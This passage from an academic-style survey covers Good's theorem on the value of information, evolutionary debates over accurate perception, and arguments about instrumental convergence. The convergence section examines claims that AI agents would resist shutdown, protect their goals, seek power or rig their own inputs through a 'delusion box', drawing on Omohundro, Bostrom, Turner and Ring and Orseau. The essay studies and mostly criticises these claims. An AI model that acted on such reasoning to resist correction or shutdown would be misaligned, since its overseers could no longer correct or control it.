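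Knowledge can also leave people worse off because of how others react to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing this in 1971. Suppose Ruth and a neighbour know that the river will flood one of their fields but not which one. Both would want to agree to share the loss. If a public survey reveals which field will flood, the one whose field is safe no longer has a selfish reason to agree. Before the result is known, both would therefore be better off without the survey. *The value of ignorance* finds something similar in a model of contracts. When there are two possible states of the world, a party gains a strategic advantage from the possibility that it has stayed uninformed, even if information is free.

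Schwarz's version is more artificial. A reliable predictor has guessed whether you will look out of the window before choosing between two boxes. She put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. You think the two possibilities are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box and can expect $1. If you do look, you will become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box. But looking can't change what she has already put there, so before you decide, you can expect only 50 cents from looking.

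Secrecy would remove some of these exceptions, though not the one about the reader of the crime novel. If Ruth could read the flood survey without her neighbour knowing, she could still make the agreement when she needed it, so the survey would be worth having from a selfish point of view.

A further exception concerns people whose evidence is too thin to give them a single probability. Some philosophers think they should use a range of probabilities instead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a bent one whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. You can take 4 for certain or a bet that pays 10 if the fair coin lands heads. The bet has an expected value of 5, so you choose it. But suppose you can first learn, for free, whether the two coins landed the same way up. If they did, the fair coin landed heads only if the bent one did, so your probability for heads spreads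 from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if they landed differently. This spreading is called dilation. If you cautiously judge each act by its lowest expected value, the bet is now worth 0 and you take the 4. You could have predicted this before you learned anything, so you would have done better not to ask. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, show how ignoring information avoids dilation.

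Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules for such beliefs. However, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) points out that cautious agents of this kind are safe if they can adopt a policy of ignoring the signal. If you could bind yourself to take the bet whatever you heard, your expected value would still be 5. Neth also reports that some theorists instead see a reason to reject any decision rule that recommends avoiding free evidence.

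Neth's own objection applies even to people with precise probabilities. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that she will conditionalise, and nobody should be certain of that, if only because a stroke might damage their reasoning. Suppose Ruth fears that she will take the forecast the wrong way round, selling when it predicts dry weather and making hay when it predicts rain. That would give her 3 on average, compared with 6 for using the forecast properly and 5 for ignoring it. If she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that she will do this, she should leave the forecast unread, even if she is in fact capable of using it properly.

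That fear would be odd with a weather forecast but is less odd with medical tests, which Neth also discusses. A man might know that any shadow on a scan will frighten him into an operation he doesn't need. Neth adds that Good's argument fails when we decide whether somebody else should learn more before choosing, because we may know that the evidence they are about to see is misleading and they can't know this.

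These exceptions limit the theorem, but it still applies widely. Most decisions don't involve predictors or spoiled plots, and a person who looks up a train time can usually trust herself to read it correctly. But Good's conclusion depends on facts about the agent and her surroundings, so the theorem doesn't show on its own that every agent should want every piece of free information.

### Does natural selection favour accurate belief?

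The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators think it is a mistake to apply the same reasoning to evolution. They reject the argument that if better information leads to better choices, animals that represent the world accurately should leave more offspring, and we should expect to have inherited fairly accurate minds. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues imagine two kinds of animal that receive the same sensations and compete for the same resources. A "Truth" animal works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then chooses the state that would be best for it. A "Fitness-only" animal works out the average benefit that goes with each sensation and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

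Their numerical example is equivalent to one with 28 pieces of fruit. Four are superb (worth 20 units of fitness each), 12 are decent (worth 4 each) and 12 are plain (worth 3 each). Some smell sweet and the rest smell sour.

| Smell | Superb | Decent | Plain | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Sour | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |

The Truth animal concludes that a sweet fruit is probably decent and a sour one probably plain, so it eats the sweet fruit and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal eats the sour fruit and gets 6.6, and its descendants eventually take over.

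Prakash and colleagues also state a general theorem that if we pick the benefits and the initial probabilities at random, the chance that the Fitness-only strategy strictly dominates is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of different sensations. With 10 sensations this minimum is 78%, and with 100 it is 98%. They conclude that our senses evolved to guide action and hide reality. *Objects of consciousness* compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon doesn't mean that the file inside the machine is blue or rectangular.

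The Truth animal is a poor representative of accurate belief, though. It works out how probable each kind of fruit is and then ignores all but the most likely kind. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain but plans as if there were none is no more faithful to the truth than someone who takes the 40% into account. The Fitness-only animal uses all the probabilities, as Good's agent does, so if they were badly wrong, its averages would be wrong too. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) raises the related question of whether a fitness-first animal needs a true model of the world to work out its payoffs or can use shortcuts.

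Hoffman's side could answer that selection might favour animals that like sour smells, without the animals calculating anything. This is possible, but it works best for an animal that faces one kind of choice. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. For laying eggs, the frog needs to see only whether a pool is good or bad, so it can treat water that is too fresh the same as water that is too salty. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a hungry frog has to tell the fresh pools from the very salty ones. If its eyes can't readjust each time its goal changes, it will do better by perceiving how salty the water is. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, as the number of independent goals increased, the fittest perceptual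 systems came to represent the world accurately.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical version of this result. When an animal must use one fixed perceptual system for many tasks, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions that matter for at least some of them, as far as the animal's capacity allows. Hoffman's result is then the special case of a single task. Dalla Riva also reports Anderson's 2015 objection that an animal perceiving only that its salt level is bad can't tell whether to look for more salt or less. Angelucci, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argues that in a changing environment, picking up apparently useless information increases fitness, up to a point.

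Another difficulty is that the benefits animals get from things are not random. If a lottery assigned a benefit to each quantity of salt, ten grams might be ideal and eleven fatal. Real bodies usually respond more smoothly, so an animal that can judge quantities can use that skill in many situations. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a follow-up to the original theorem, defends counting all possible payoff functions equally, on the grounds that this is the standard unbiased measure and that anyone who prefers another must justify it from the logic of natural selection. But physics and chemistry already give us reasons to expect some payoff functions more than others, and those reasons don't have to come from the logic of selection.

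Hoffman and his collaborators are right that selection favors accuracy only where it helps an animal survive and reproduce. This is a serious problem for the assumption that evolution gave us a general love of truth, or senses that reveal everything, but less of a problem for the claim that animals with many needs will tend to perceive accurately the features of the world that matter to them. People can also extend their senses with instruments. A biologist with a salinity meter can distinguish pools that look identical to the frog, although Hoffman would point out that she still has to read the meter with evolved eyes.

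### How much knowledge to look for

Nearly every agent that has goals and is uncertain how to achieve them will find some knowledge useful. Relevant knowledge therefore serves different goals, such as a doctor's and a poisoner's, though the two will often want different facts and may want the same fact for opposite reasons. An agent has no use for information if one act is best for it in every possible situation, as with a hermit who wants only to sit still.

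Good's proof assigns no utility to knowledge itself. In Ruth's example, all the value comes from grass and hay. If we added a term for the pleasure of understanding the weather, the forecast would be worth more to her, but the extra value would come from our assumption and not from the theorem. An agent whose only goal is knowledge is a different case for the same reason, since we assume from the start that it values knowledge for its own sake.

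The theorem also does not support producing knowledge without limit. Suppose Ruth has the 80% forecast and can consult a second one that is equally reliable and makes its errors independently. She can expect 6.16 with both forecasts, compared with 6 with one. However many she consults, she cannot expect more than 7, because that is what she could expect if she knew the weather for certain. Once another forecast costs more than it adds, she has reason to stop consulting them.

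A defender of open-ended inquiry can reply that we rarely know in advance which discoveries will be useful. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages. A society that will face many unforeseen decisions therefore has good reason to pay for some research with no obvious application. This is a strong argument for basic science, but it still rests on usefulness, and society has to weigh funding for the research against funding for hospitals and schools.

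New knowledge also tends to spread, whereas Good's theorem concerns one person who gets information for her own decision. A bank engineer who finds a quick way to open the bank's safes may help the bank if she tells only her manager. If she publishes the method, burglars can use it too, and the bank may end up worse off than if nobody had discovered it.

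## How far does the instrumental argument for self-preservation reach?

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will survive to act on what she learns. A forecast would be no use to Ruth if she died before the grass was ready to cut. Staying alive therefore seems at least as widely useful as knowledge, and some writers on AI have concluded that almost any intelligent agent will try to survive.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and stop anyone from modifying their goals. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Self-protection is therefore a default goal only in the sense that we should expect it. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, he expected it because an advanced system will probably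 be best placed to achieve its own goals.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent with a final goal about the future will often have an instrumental reason to go on existing, even if it places no final value on its own existence. If it still exists later, it can often do something then that makes success more likely. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, which it can't do if somebody has switched it off.

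Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to keeping one's goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, these things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. If he is right, we can predict some of what a machine will do even if, as the orthogonality thesis implies, its final goal could be almost anything. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but hardly anyone has an urge to do it.

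For some goals, an agent can finish its part early. A man who wants a letter to reach his sister has done his part once he posts it, and the letter will arrive whether or not he is still alive. Bostrom replies that an agent may have reason to continue if it can't be certain that it has finished. A machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep counting them to be sure. If the first count makes it 99% certain and the second 99.9%, the second count is worth only 0.9% of the goal's value, and later counts are worth even less. The machine would still keep counting if doing so had no drawback and it had nothing better to do. But if each count had even a small fixed drawback, the machine would eventually stop. Limited goals can therefore give an agent some reason to stay in existence almost indefinitely, but the reason soon becomes so weak that nearly anything could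 outweigh it.

### When somebody else can do the work

Omohundro's reason also assumes that nobody else would pursue the agent's goal as well as the agent would. We can define the instrumental worth of an agent's survival as how much better its goal would fare with the agent than without it. Suppose Mira leads a project to breed a blight-resistant potato, and the project has a 0.60 chance of success if she continues. The worth of her continuing, as a share of the project's value, depends on the project's chance of success without her.

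| If Mira does not continue | Chance of success without her | Worth of her continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces her | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| An equally good successor takes over | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A better successor takes over | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The equally good successor has a slightly lower chance of success than Mira because handing over the work takes time. If a better plant breeder is available, Mira's goal gives her a reason to step aside. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody will replace her, a 30% chance that someone equally good will, and a 20% chance that someone better will. The project's chance of success without her is then 0.355, and her continuing raises that chance by 0.245, to 0.6.

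An agent that cares only about its goal may even have reason to make its own survival matter less. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Mira will die during the project and that nobody could replace her. The chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.50. If she trains an equally good successor, it rises to 0.59, while the amount her survival adds to the chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.05. Her goal therefore gives her reason to train the successor, although doing so removes nine tenths of her instrumental reason to stay alive.

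A successor who would rather breed tulips wouldn't advance the original goal, however skilled he was. Bostrom therefore thinks that preserving a goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. He points out that software can easily change bodies or make exact copies of itself, so an artificial agent may have little instrumental reason to preserve any particular copy. In such cases his argument supports preserving something that pursues the goal, which needn't be the original agent.

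Bostrom claims that some means increase the chances of success, but we need to know what they are being compared with. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that arguments like Bostrom's require an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the main kinds of account supports their alarming conclusions. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be on some baseline. Mira promotes the project by staying if the baseline is that nobody replaces her, but she hinders it if the baseline is that a better successor does. A defender of Bostrom can reply that an agent can choose what to do without a theory of promotion, by comparing its options as Good's agent does. This seems right, but we can't conclude that the comparison generally favours survival until we know what the options are.

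### Counting goals

Another way to support the thesis is to ask what proportion of all possible goals would favour staying in existence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function represents the goal by giving each state a score. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

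For example, suppose a robot can shut itself down for good or spend the rest of its existence in a library, a workshop or a garden. It can reach all four final states equally easily. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so the time it takes to reach a state doesn't matter. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each final state independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of reward functions, and staying on is best for the other three quarters.

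Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, so they don't need to assume that rewards are drawn at random. If the rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. The proportion can be different in more complicated environments. But wherever the agent could remain in some state other than shutdown, the theorem guarantees that avoiding shutdown does at least as well as shutdown in at least half of the arrangements. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

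They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but the usual score is replaced, most reward functions still favour not dying immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes, while a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen.

The figure of three quarters for the robot depends on what we assume about its goals and on how we divide up the outcomes.

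| Assumption | Reward functions that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| Independent rewards from one distribution | 75% |
| Shutdown's reward is anywhere from 0 to 2, the others' from 0 to 1 | 37.5% |
| The robot likes the library, workshop and garden equally | 50% |
| The robot has to cross a hallway first and cares only about the next moment | 50% |
| There are nine separate states of being shut down | 25% |

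In the second row, shutdown's reward is above 1 in half of the cases, and shutdown always wins those. It wins a quarter of the remaining cases, so it wins 62.5% of the time overall. A designer might produce goals like these by rewarding a machine for accepting shutdown. In the third row, three rooms offer no more than one room would. In the fourth, the robot compares only shutdown and the hallway.

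The last row changes only how finely we describe the robot's being off. With *m* final states in which the robot is on and *k* in which it is off, the share that favours staying on is *m*/(*m* + *k*), so we can make it as small as we like by adding more off states. Thorstad (2026) turns this into an objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then make dangerous agents harmless just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, then we shouldn't use the number of states to predict what the agent will do when facing ordinary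 shutdown either.

Turner and colleagues could answer that the workshop and the garden differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas counting one sheep is much like counting another. This is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about which differences agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold whatever they cared about.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives us someone who robs old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options would greatly increase the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He argues that a machine trained to understand what people care about likewise wouldn't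 need luck to accept shutdown.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They say that they weight every arrangement equally, although some may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that finding one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) improves on this by extending the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible, but somebody still has to say which ones are. Thorstad's own confidence rests on a comparison with how people learn morality, and a machine might understand why people object to something and still do it. Whether training produces agents that accept shutdown depends on the training, so neither side can settle it by counting arrangements.

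The proofs also cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and agents usually can't observe everything relevant. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why this would happen. The robot in the example has nobody to overpower, so its preference for the garden is weak evidence of what it would do to someone standing next to the switch.

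### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random strength to her desire for each possible outcome. On average, she wants no outcome more than any other, and how much she wants one is independent of how much she wants the rest. She can also care about which act she performs as well as its results. In a single decision between two options, Sia's desires are then equally likely to favour either. This applies to a choice between surviving and not surviving, provided no further choices depend on it.

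This is compatible with the 75% for the robot, because staying on gives the robot a choice between three rooms. Gallow finds that Sia, too, is more likely to choose options that lead to more choices later. But having more choices is different from staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Gallow shows that if Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option at the start, other things being equal. If the game lasts at most two rounds, each way of living or dying counts as a separate outcome, and the strengths of her desires follow a normal distribution, she plays in the first round about 64% of the time.

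Her desires produce this result because she is as likely to want an outcome in which she dies as one in which she lives. Another choice attracts her because she can pick whichever option turns out to suit her, and the risk of death doesn't count against it on average. An agent that wanted to calculate the digits of π would count that risk against it, since it couldn't calculate any more digits if the gun killed it.

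If Sia's desires are random, she is also more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome, while each of two others leads to one of two outcomes on the toss of a coin. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she will choose the certain option about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. She may want the certain outcome very strongly, whereas a coin toss tends to average a good outcome with a less good one. This may not help the case for self-preservation because, as Gallow points out, if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it.

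Gallow's results are a serious objection to the claim that survival is useful for almost any goal we could define, but they are less damaging to a claim about the goals people are likely to give machines. People build machines to do things, and a machine usually has to be running to do them. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's supporters often describe a superintelligence's goals as a draw from a vast space of possible minds. Bostrom's supporters could instead say that most useful tasks require a machine to stay on until it finishes. But this narrower claim depends on facts about the tasks, such as how long they take and whether another machine could complete them.

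### Keeping the same goal

Of the means on Bostrom's list, preserving one's own desires does best in Gallow's analysis. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take the first prize. Because she may also care whether her desires change, there are three possible outcomes, and two of them are open to her if she keeps her desires. If her present desires are random, there is a two in three chance that she most wants one of those two, and so will keep her desires.

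Bostrom himself argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future, but he allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Storing a complicated goal may also take more resources than the goal is worth in the rare situations where the complications matter.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise what they call a timing problem for this part of the thesis. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it doesn't violate this requirement. Foot's traveller isn't irrational if he decides not to go home after all and lets the train leave.

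Bostrom's defenders can distinguish between changing one's mind and arranging for one's mind to change. A traveller who badly wants to get home might find a pill that would make him want to stay in the station. While he is deciding whether to take it, he still wants to get home, and taking it is a poor way to do that. So the reply seems to work when the agent considers changing a goal before doing so. It works less well when an agent loses interest, as people often do, because there may be no moment at which it has the old goal and chooses to act against it.

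The timing problem concerns goals rather than survival. An agent that is about to stop existing usually still has its goal, and can see that the goal will be less likely to be achieved. But a reason to survive for the sake of a goal lasts only as long as the agent has that goal. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right that instrumental rationality allows an agent to drop a goal, it also allows the agent to lose its instrumental reason to survive.

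### Being useful and being worth pursuing

Even when survival would help an agent, the agent may not try hard to secure it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him get many things he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he might well fail and he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad similarly distinguishes means that would help an agent achieve its goals from means it is likely to pursue. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

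In Mira's case, continuing is worth 0.05 of the project's value if an equally good successor is ready to take over. Suppose the institute plans to replace her, and she could stop it only by starting a legal dispute that would lower the project's chance of success by 0.08. The project would then do better if she left without a dispute. If she could keep her job only by forging a reference, and she cared about honesty as well as the project, she might refuse even if the forgery didn't harm the project.

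A defender of Bostrom might say that a superintelligence could get what it needs at a much lower cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent indifferent to honesty. But some costs, such as time and the risk of failure, do tend to fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever else it wants. Bostrom's worry is greatest for an agent with one goal and no scruples, because nothing would stop it from doing great harm to others for a very small benefit.

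The argument from usefulness therefore gives an agent a strong reason to survive only if its goal depends on what it does in the future, nobody else is ready to do the job about as well, and surviving doesn't require giving up too much of anything else it values. Many people and machines will meet these conditions some of the time. A nurse on a night shift with no colleague within fifty miles meets them until somebody arrives to relieve her.

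### Agents that want only to know

For most agents, knowledge is a means too, and Bostrom thinks its usefulness is similarly limited. An agent with reliable advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and both learning and thinking use resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that valued only knowledge could hardly give up part of its brain like this, so it ought to provide the best case for the argument from knowledge to survival.

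Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* defines an agent of this kind by combining features of two mathematical ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every computable hypothesis and giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI uses the same method to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could carry out either method exactly. AIXI also needs a reward signal, so in practice somebody has to act as its teacher. Orseau's agent also chooses actions, but its only aim is to explore its whole world as well as possible, so it doesn't need a teacher.

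A simplified version of such an agent might begin with eight equally likely hypotheses about its world. A test that rules out four of them gives it one bit of information. After three tests that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, it knows which one is true. A test whose result all eight hypotheses predict gives it no information, so it has no reason to run it. The agent aims to generate knowledge, since it gets no credit for going over what it has already learned.

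*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares this agent with three others, all modelled on AIXI. Each agent has a "delusion box", which lets it replace its inputs with any others it chooses.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it could do with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The highest rewards in its inputs | Show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Inputs that indicate it has reached its goal | Show itself success |
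| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Show itself a blank screen and predict another |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its world | Very little |

The LessWrong entry *delusion box* explains that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box regardless of the effect on the rest of the world, because its score depends only on its inputs. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such motive, since it can't learn which of its hypotheses about the world is true from inputs it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four that behaves completely as expected.

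The prediction-seeking agent resembles someone who has only the second of James's two aims, avoiding errors, and achieves it by making sure that nothing unexpected happens. An engineer who tried to build an inquirer by rewarding it only for being right might get a machine that does nothing but watch a blank screen, because a blank screen is easy to predict.

Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by treating each agent's code as part of the world, where other things can read and change it. They find that under reasonable circumstances the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to preserve its own code. Suppose the agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every moment for the next 1,000 moments. It can't get a higher reward, but if somebody deletes it after 400 moments, it loses 600. A successor wouldn't help, because the successor's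 rewards don't add to the agent's total. The agent is therefore in the same position as Mira with no replacement, however many other agents there are.

The other agents' definitions give them reasons to protect themselves. The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for each correct prediction, so it should also want to keep its comfortable arrangement going. A goal-seeking agent that needs to succeed only once has little to lose after convincing itself that it has. The knowledge-seeking agent has to survive with its code intact for as long as it expects to learn more. This reason disappears after the third test if its world contains only three bits of information, but it may never disappear if there is always more to learn.

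Even then, much depends on whose knowledge the agent wants. The knowledge-seeking agent cares about the information it gains itself, so it can't leave the work to others. An agent that wanted someone to gain the information, no matter who, would be in Mira's position and might shut itself down to free a telescope for a better astronomer.

Suppose a knowledge-seeking probe orbiting Saturn has enough fuel for five more years and expects to gain 10 units of information a year, or 50 in total, if it stays in orbit. If it dives into the atmosphere instead, it will be destroyed within minutes but will gain 60 units first. The probe would dive because it would gain more information that way, whereas an agent that wanted to keep what it knew would have a reason to stay in orbit.

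## Does being useful for almost any goal make something worth pursuing for itself?

The Saturn probe wants knowledge only because we assumed it does. Someone still undecided about their final values might try to choose them by looking at what is useful as a means. If knowledge and survival are useful to almost every agent, whatever its goals, perhaps they are worth valuing for their own sake.

Roko Mijic, a British blogger, made roughly this proposal in 2008. He called the things that the great majority of agents would pursue as means "universal instrumental values", and suggested that we adopt them as our final values. His candidates overlapped with Omohundro's basic drives and included creativity. Mijic's blog is no longer at its old address, and most people now learn of the proposal from a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, so our account of its motive comes partly from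 a critic. According to Yudkowsky, Mijic thought his values more objective than philosophers' lists of good things, such as William Frankena's, which includes life, health, truth and knowledge. Mijic wanted a better reason for including life and knowledge, one that didn't depend on human taste.

People who say that the common means are the real ends could be making any of three claims. They may be predicting that more and more agents will come to hold these values. They may mean that an agent that has these values will keep them. Or they may mean that the values are right, and that an agent without them is making a mistake. The first two claims don't establish the third, because something can spread and persist without being good, as bindweed does in a garden.

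Mijic was talking about which values are right. He wanted a precise version of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits. He told Yudkowsky's readers that it would be far too dangerous to write any brand new philosophical idea into a powerful AI's goals, and that designers should concentrate on the values people already have.

Richard Hollerith reduced the means useful for almost any goal to two aims, which he called "goal system zero". One is to make the process that carries out the goals more secure and robust, which he expected would involve sending machines out from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. The other is to refine that process's model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology. This goal system comes very close to making survival and knowledge-generation the only final values.

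Hollerith, who later described his loyalty to goal system zero in the past tense, said that during that time he valued his own life only for its usefulness to the system. He would therefore have had the same reason as Mira to make way for a better successor. The system's two aims, security and information, can also conflict, as they would for the Saturn probe. Goal system zero doesn't determine how much security is worth giving up for more information, so Hollerith would have needed a further value judgement to decide.

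### Driving with no destination

Yudkowsky's best-known objection uses the example of driving. Driving is useful for getting to shops and dinner parties, and nearly every intelligent agent needs to travel somewhere. But someone who therefore valued travel for its own sake would start driving around with no destination.

Many people reasonably enjoy a drive to nowhere, because they like the hills or an hour away from the telephone. Plumbers and ambulance crews also need to travel, but their need is no part of what makes the drive worth taking. The example leaves open whether a useful thing could also have final value, but it suggests that the final value would have to come from something other than the usefulness.

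He also says that the proposal counts usefulness twice. Suppose a charity has £100. Spending it on vaccines this year would do 120 units of good, and keeping it until next year would do 100, so the charity should spend it. Now suppose the trustees notice that money is useful to every charity, and count each pound in the bank as worth half a unit for its own sake. This adds 50 units to the value of keeping the money, even though the original 100 already included its usefulness. Keeping it now scores 150, so they don't spend it, and if they face the same choice every year, they will never buy vaccines. Any weight above a fifth of a unit per pound would have the same effect.

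The double-counting objection applies to adding a final value to the ones we have, as the trustees did, while the aimless-driving objection applies to replacing our final values, as the driver did. According to Yudkowsky, Mijic wanted us to get all our final values from the common means, so the problem he had to deal with is aimlessness. If everybody took his advice, there would also be no other goals left for the common means to serve. Mijic could say that he was counting possible agents, most of whom will never exist and so can't take advice. His count would then stay the same, but it is hard to see why anyone should take their goals from creatures who will never exist.

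The proposal also needs a rule for deciding which means qualify. Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had no such rule and was choosing the ones people like, since the proposal included creativity but not driving. Mijic could have said that driving is too specific, because many agents will never see a road, but this doesn't explain why moving about in general should be left out. One reader argued that destroying every agent with different goals would remove many obstacles, so it too looks like a means that most agents could use. Another replied that animals rarely wage war on the rest of their species, because it would do them more harm than good. This is a sensible point about animals but a poor defence of Mijic, because it implies that if weapons made killing our rivals worthwhile, we ought to value it for its own sake.

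A commenter named Carl objected that an agent that wants as much suffering as possible and one that wants as much pleasure as possible would each want itself and its allies to become more powerful, and would prefer the other to be weak. Mijic clarified that he meant agents considered one at a time. But then the agents agree only in the way that Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V do in a joke Kant repeats, where Francis says that he wants what his brother Charles wants, namely Milan. Every agent may have a use for "my survival", but the phrase refers to a different agent's survival each time. It doesn't follow that survival in general is good, or that one agent should care whether another survives.

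### Who cares what most agents want?

Yudkowsky pointed out that no means is strictly universal. For any button, there could be a mind whose only goal is never to press it. Mijic therefore has to talk about most agents, which requires deciding how much weight each possible mind gets. The results about shutdown and Dreamland showed how much can depend on this decision. Yudkowsky was willing to overlook this problem. Once we fix the weights and agree on what counts as the same action, the number of agents that pursue something as a means is a matter of fact. The number of healthy people in Leeds is also a matter of fact, so if having a definite answer made a question the right one to base values on, we would have just as much reason to base them on health.

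To explain why the number of agents impressed Mijic so much, Yudkowsky imagined creatures who care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which must be a prime number. One creature can show another that a heap of 91 is wrong by pointing out that 7 × 13 is 91, and the other will be appalled. We can check the multiplication and still not mind the heap. Yudkowsky thought that "most agents want this" works the same way. It is a powerful argument for someone who already values universality, but a machine that wants only paperclips could accept it as true and go on making paperclips.

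Yudkowsky can't dismiss Mijic's values merely because some minds, such as the paperclip machine, are unmoved by them. The machine is equally unmoved by health and happiness, which Yudkowsky still thinks are right, and he says explicitly that an argument about values can be good even if some minds would ignore it. But Yudkowsky can say that Mijic's values have lost the advantage Mijic claimed for them. Mijic preferred them to Frankena's list because that list seemed to rest on human preferences, but his own choice turns out to rest on a preference too. Without that advantage, the aimless driving counts heavily against him.

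Mijic at first thought that the criticism relied on an impossible standard. If an ethical theory is objective only when every possible mind would accept it, no theory is objective, because somebody could write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. He thought that facts about the world might still single out certain values. After thinking it over for what he said was a long time, he accepted most of the criticism and agreed that preferring universal values is one more preference, which a person could reject. He still suspected that some set of values might be "objectively canonical", but no longer saw why anybody should care.

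Another reader tried to save the appeal to numbers by making it refer to itself. Suppose a group of agents counts as moral whatever most members of the group, all of whom follow this same rule, consider moral. Every member then has to accept the majority's verdict, but the rule doesn't determine what that verdict will be. By the rule, the members would be correct if they all approved of torture and equally correct if they all condemned it. The reader admitted that such a group could settle permanently on approving of torture.

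### Wanting something because it helps to want it

Usefulness might support final values in a less direct way. The social sciences often assume that reason can select means but not ends. In *Choosing Ends* (2008), the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguishes this from the more modest idea that choosing rationally involves looking for effective means to one's ends, which doesn't imply that it involves nothing else. He thinks people can choose their final ends rationally, because some of their goals can be achieved only by acquiring new ones.

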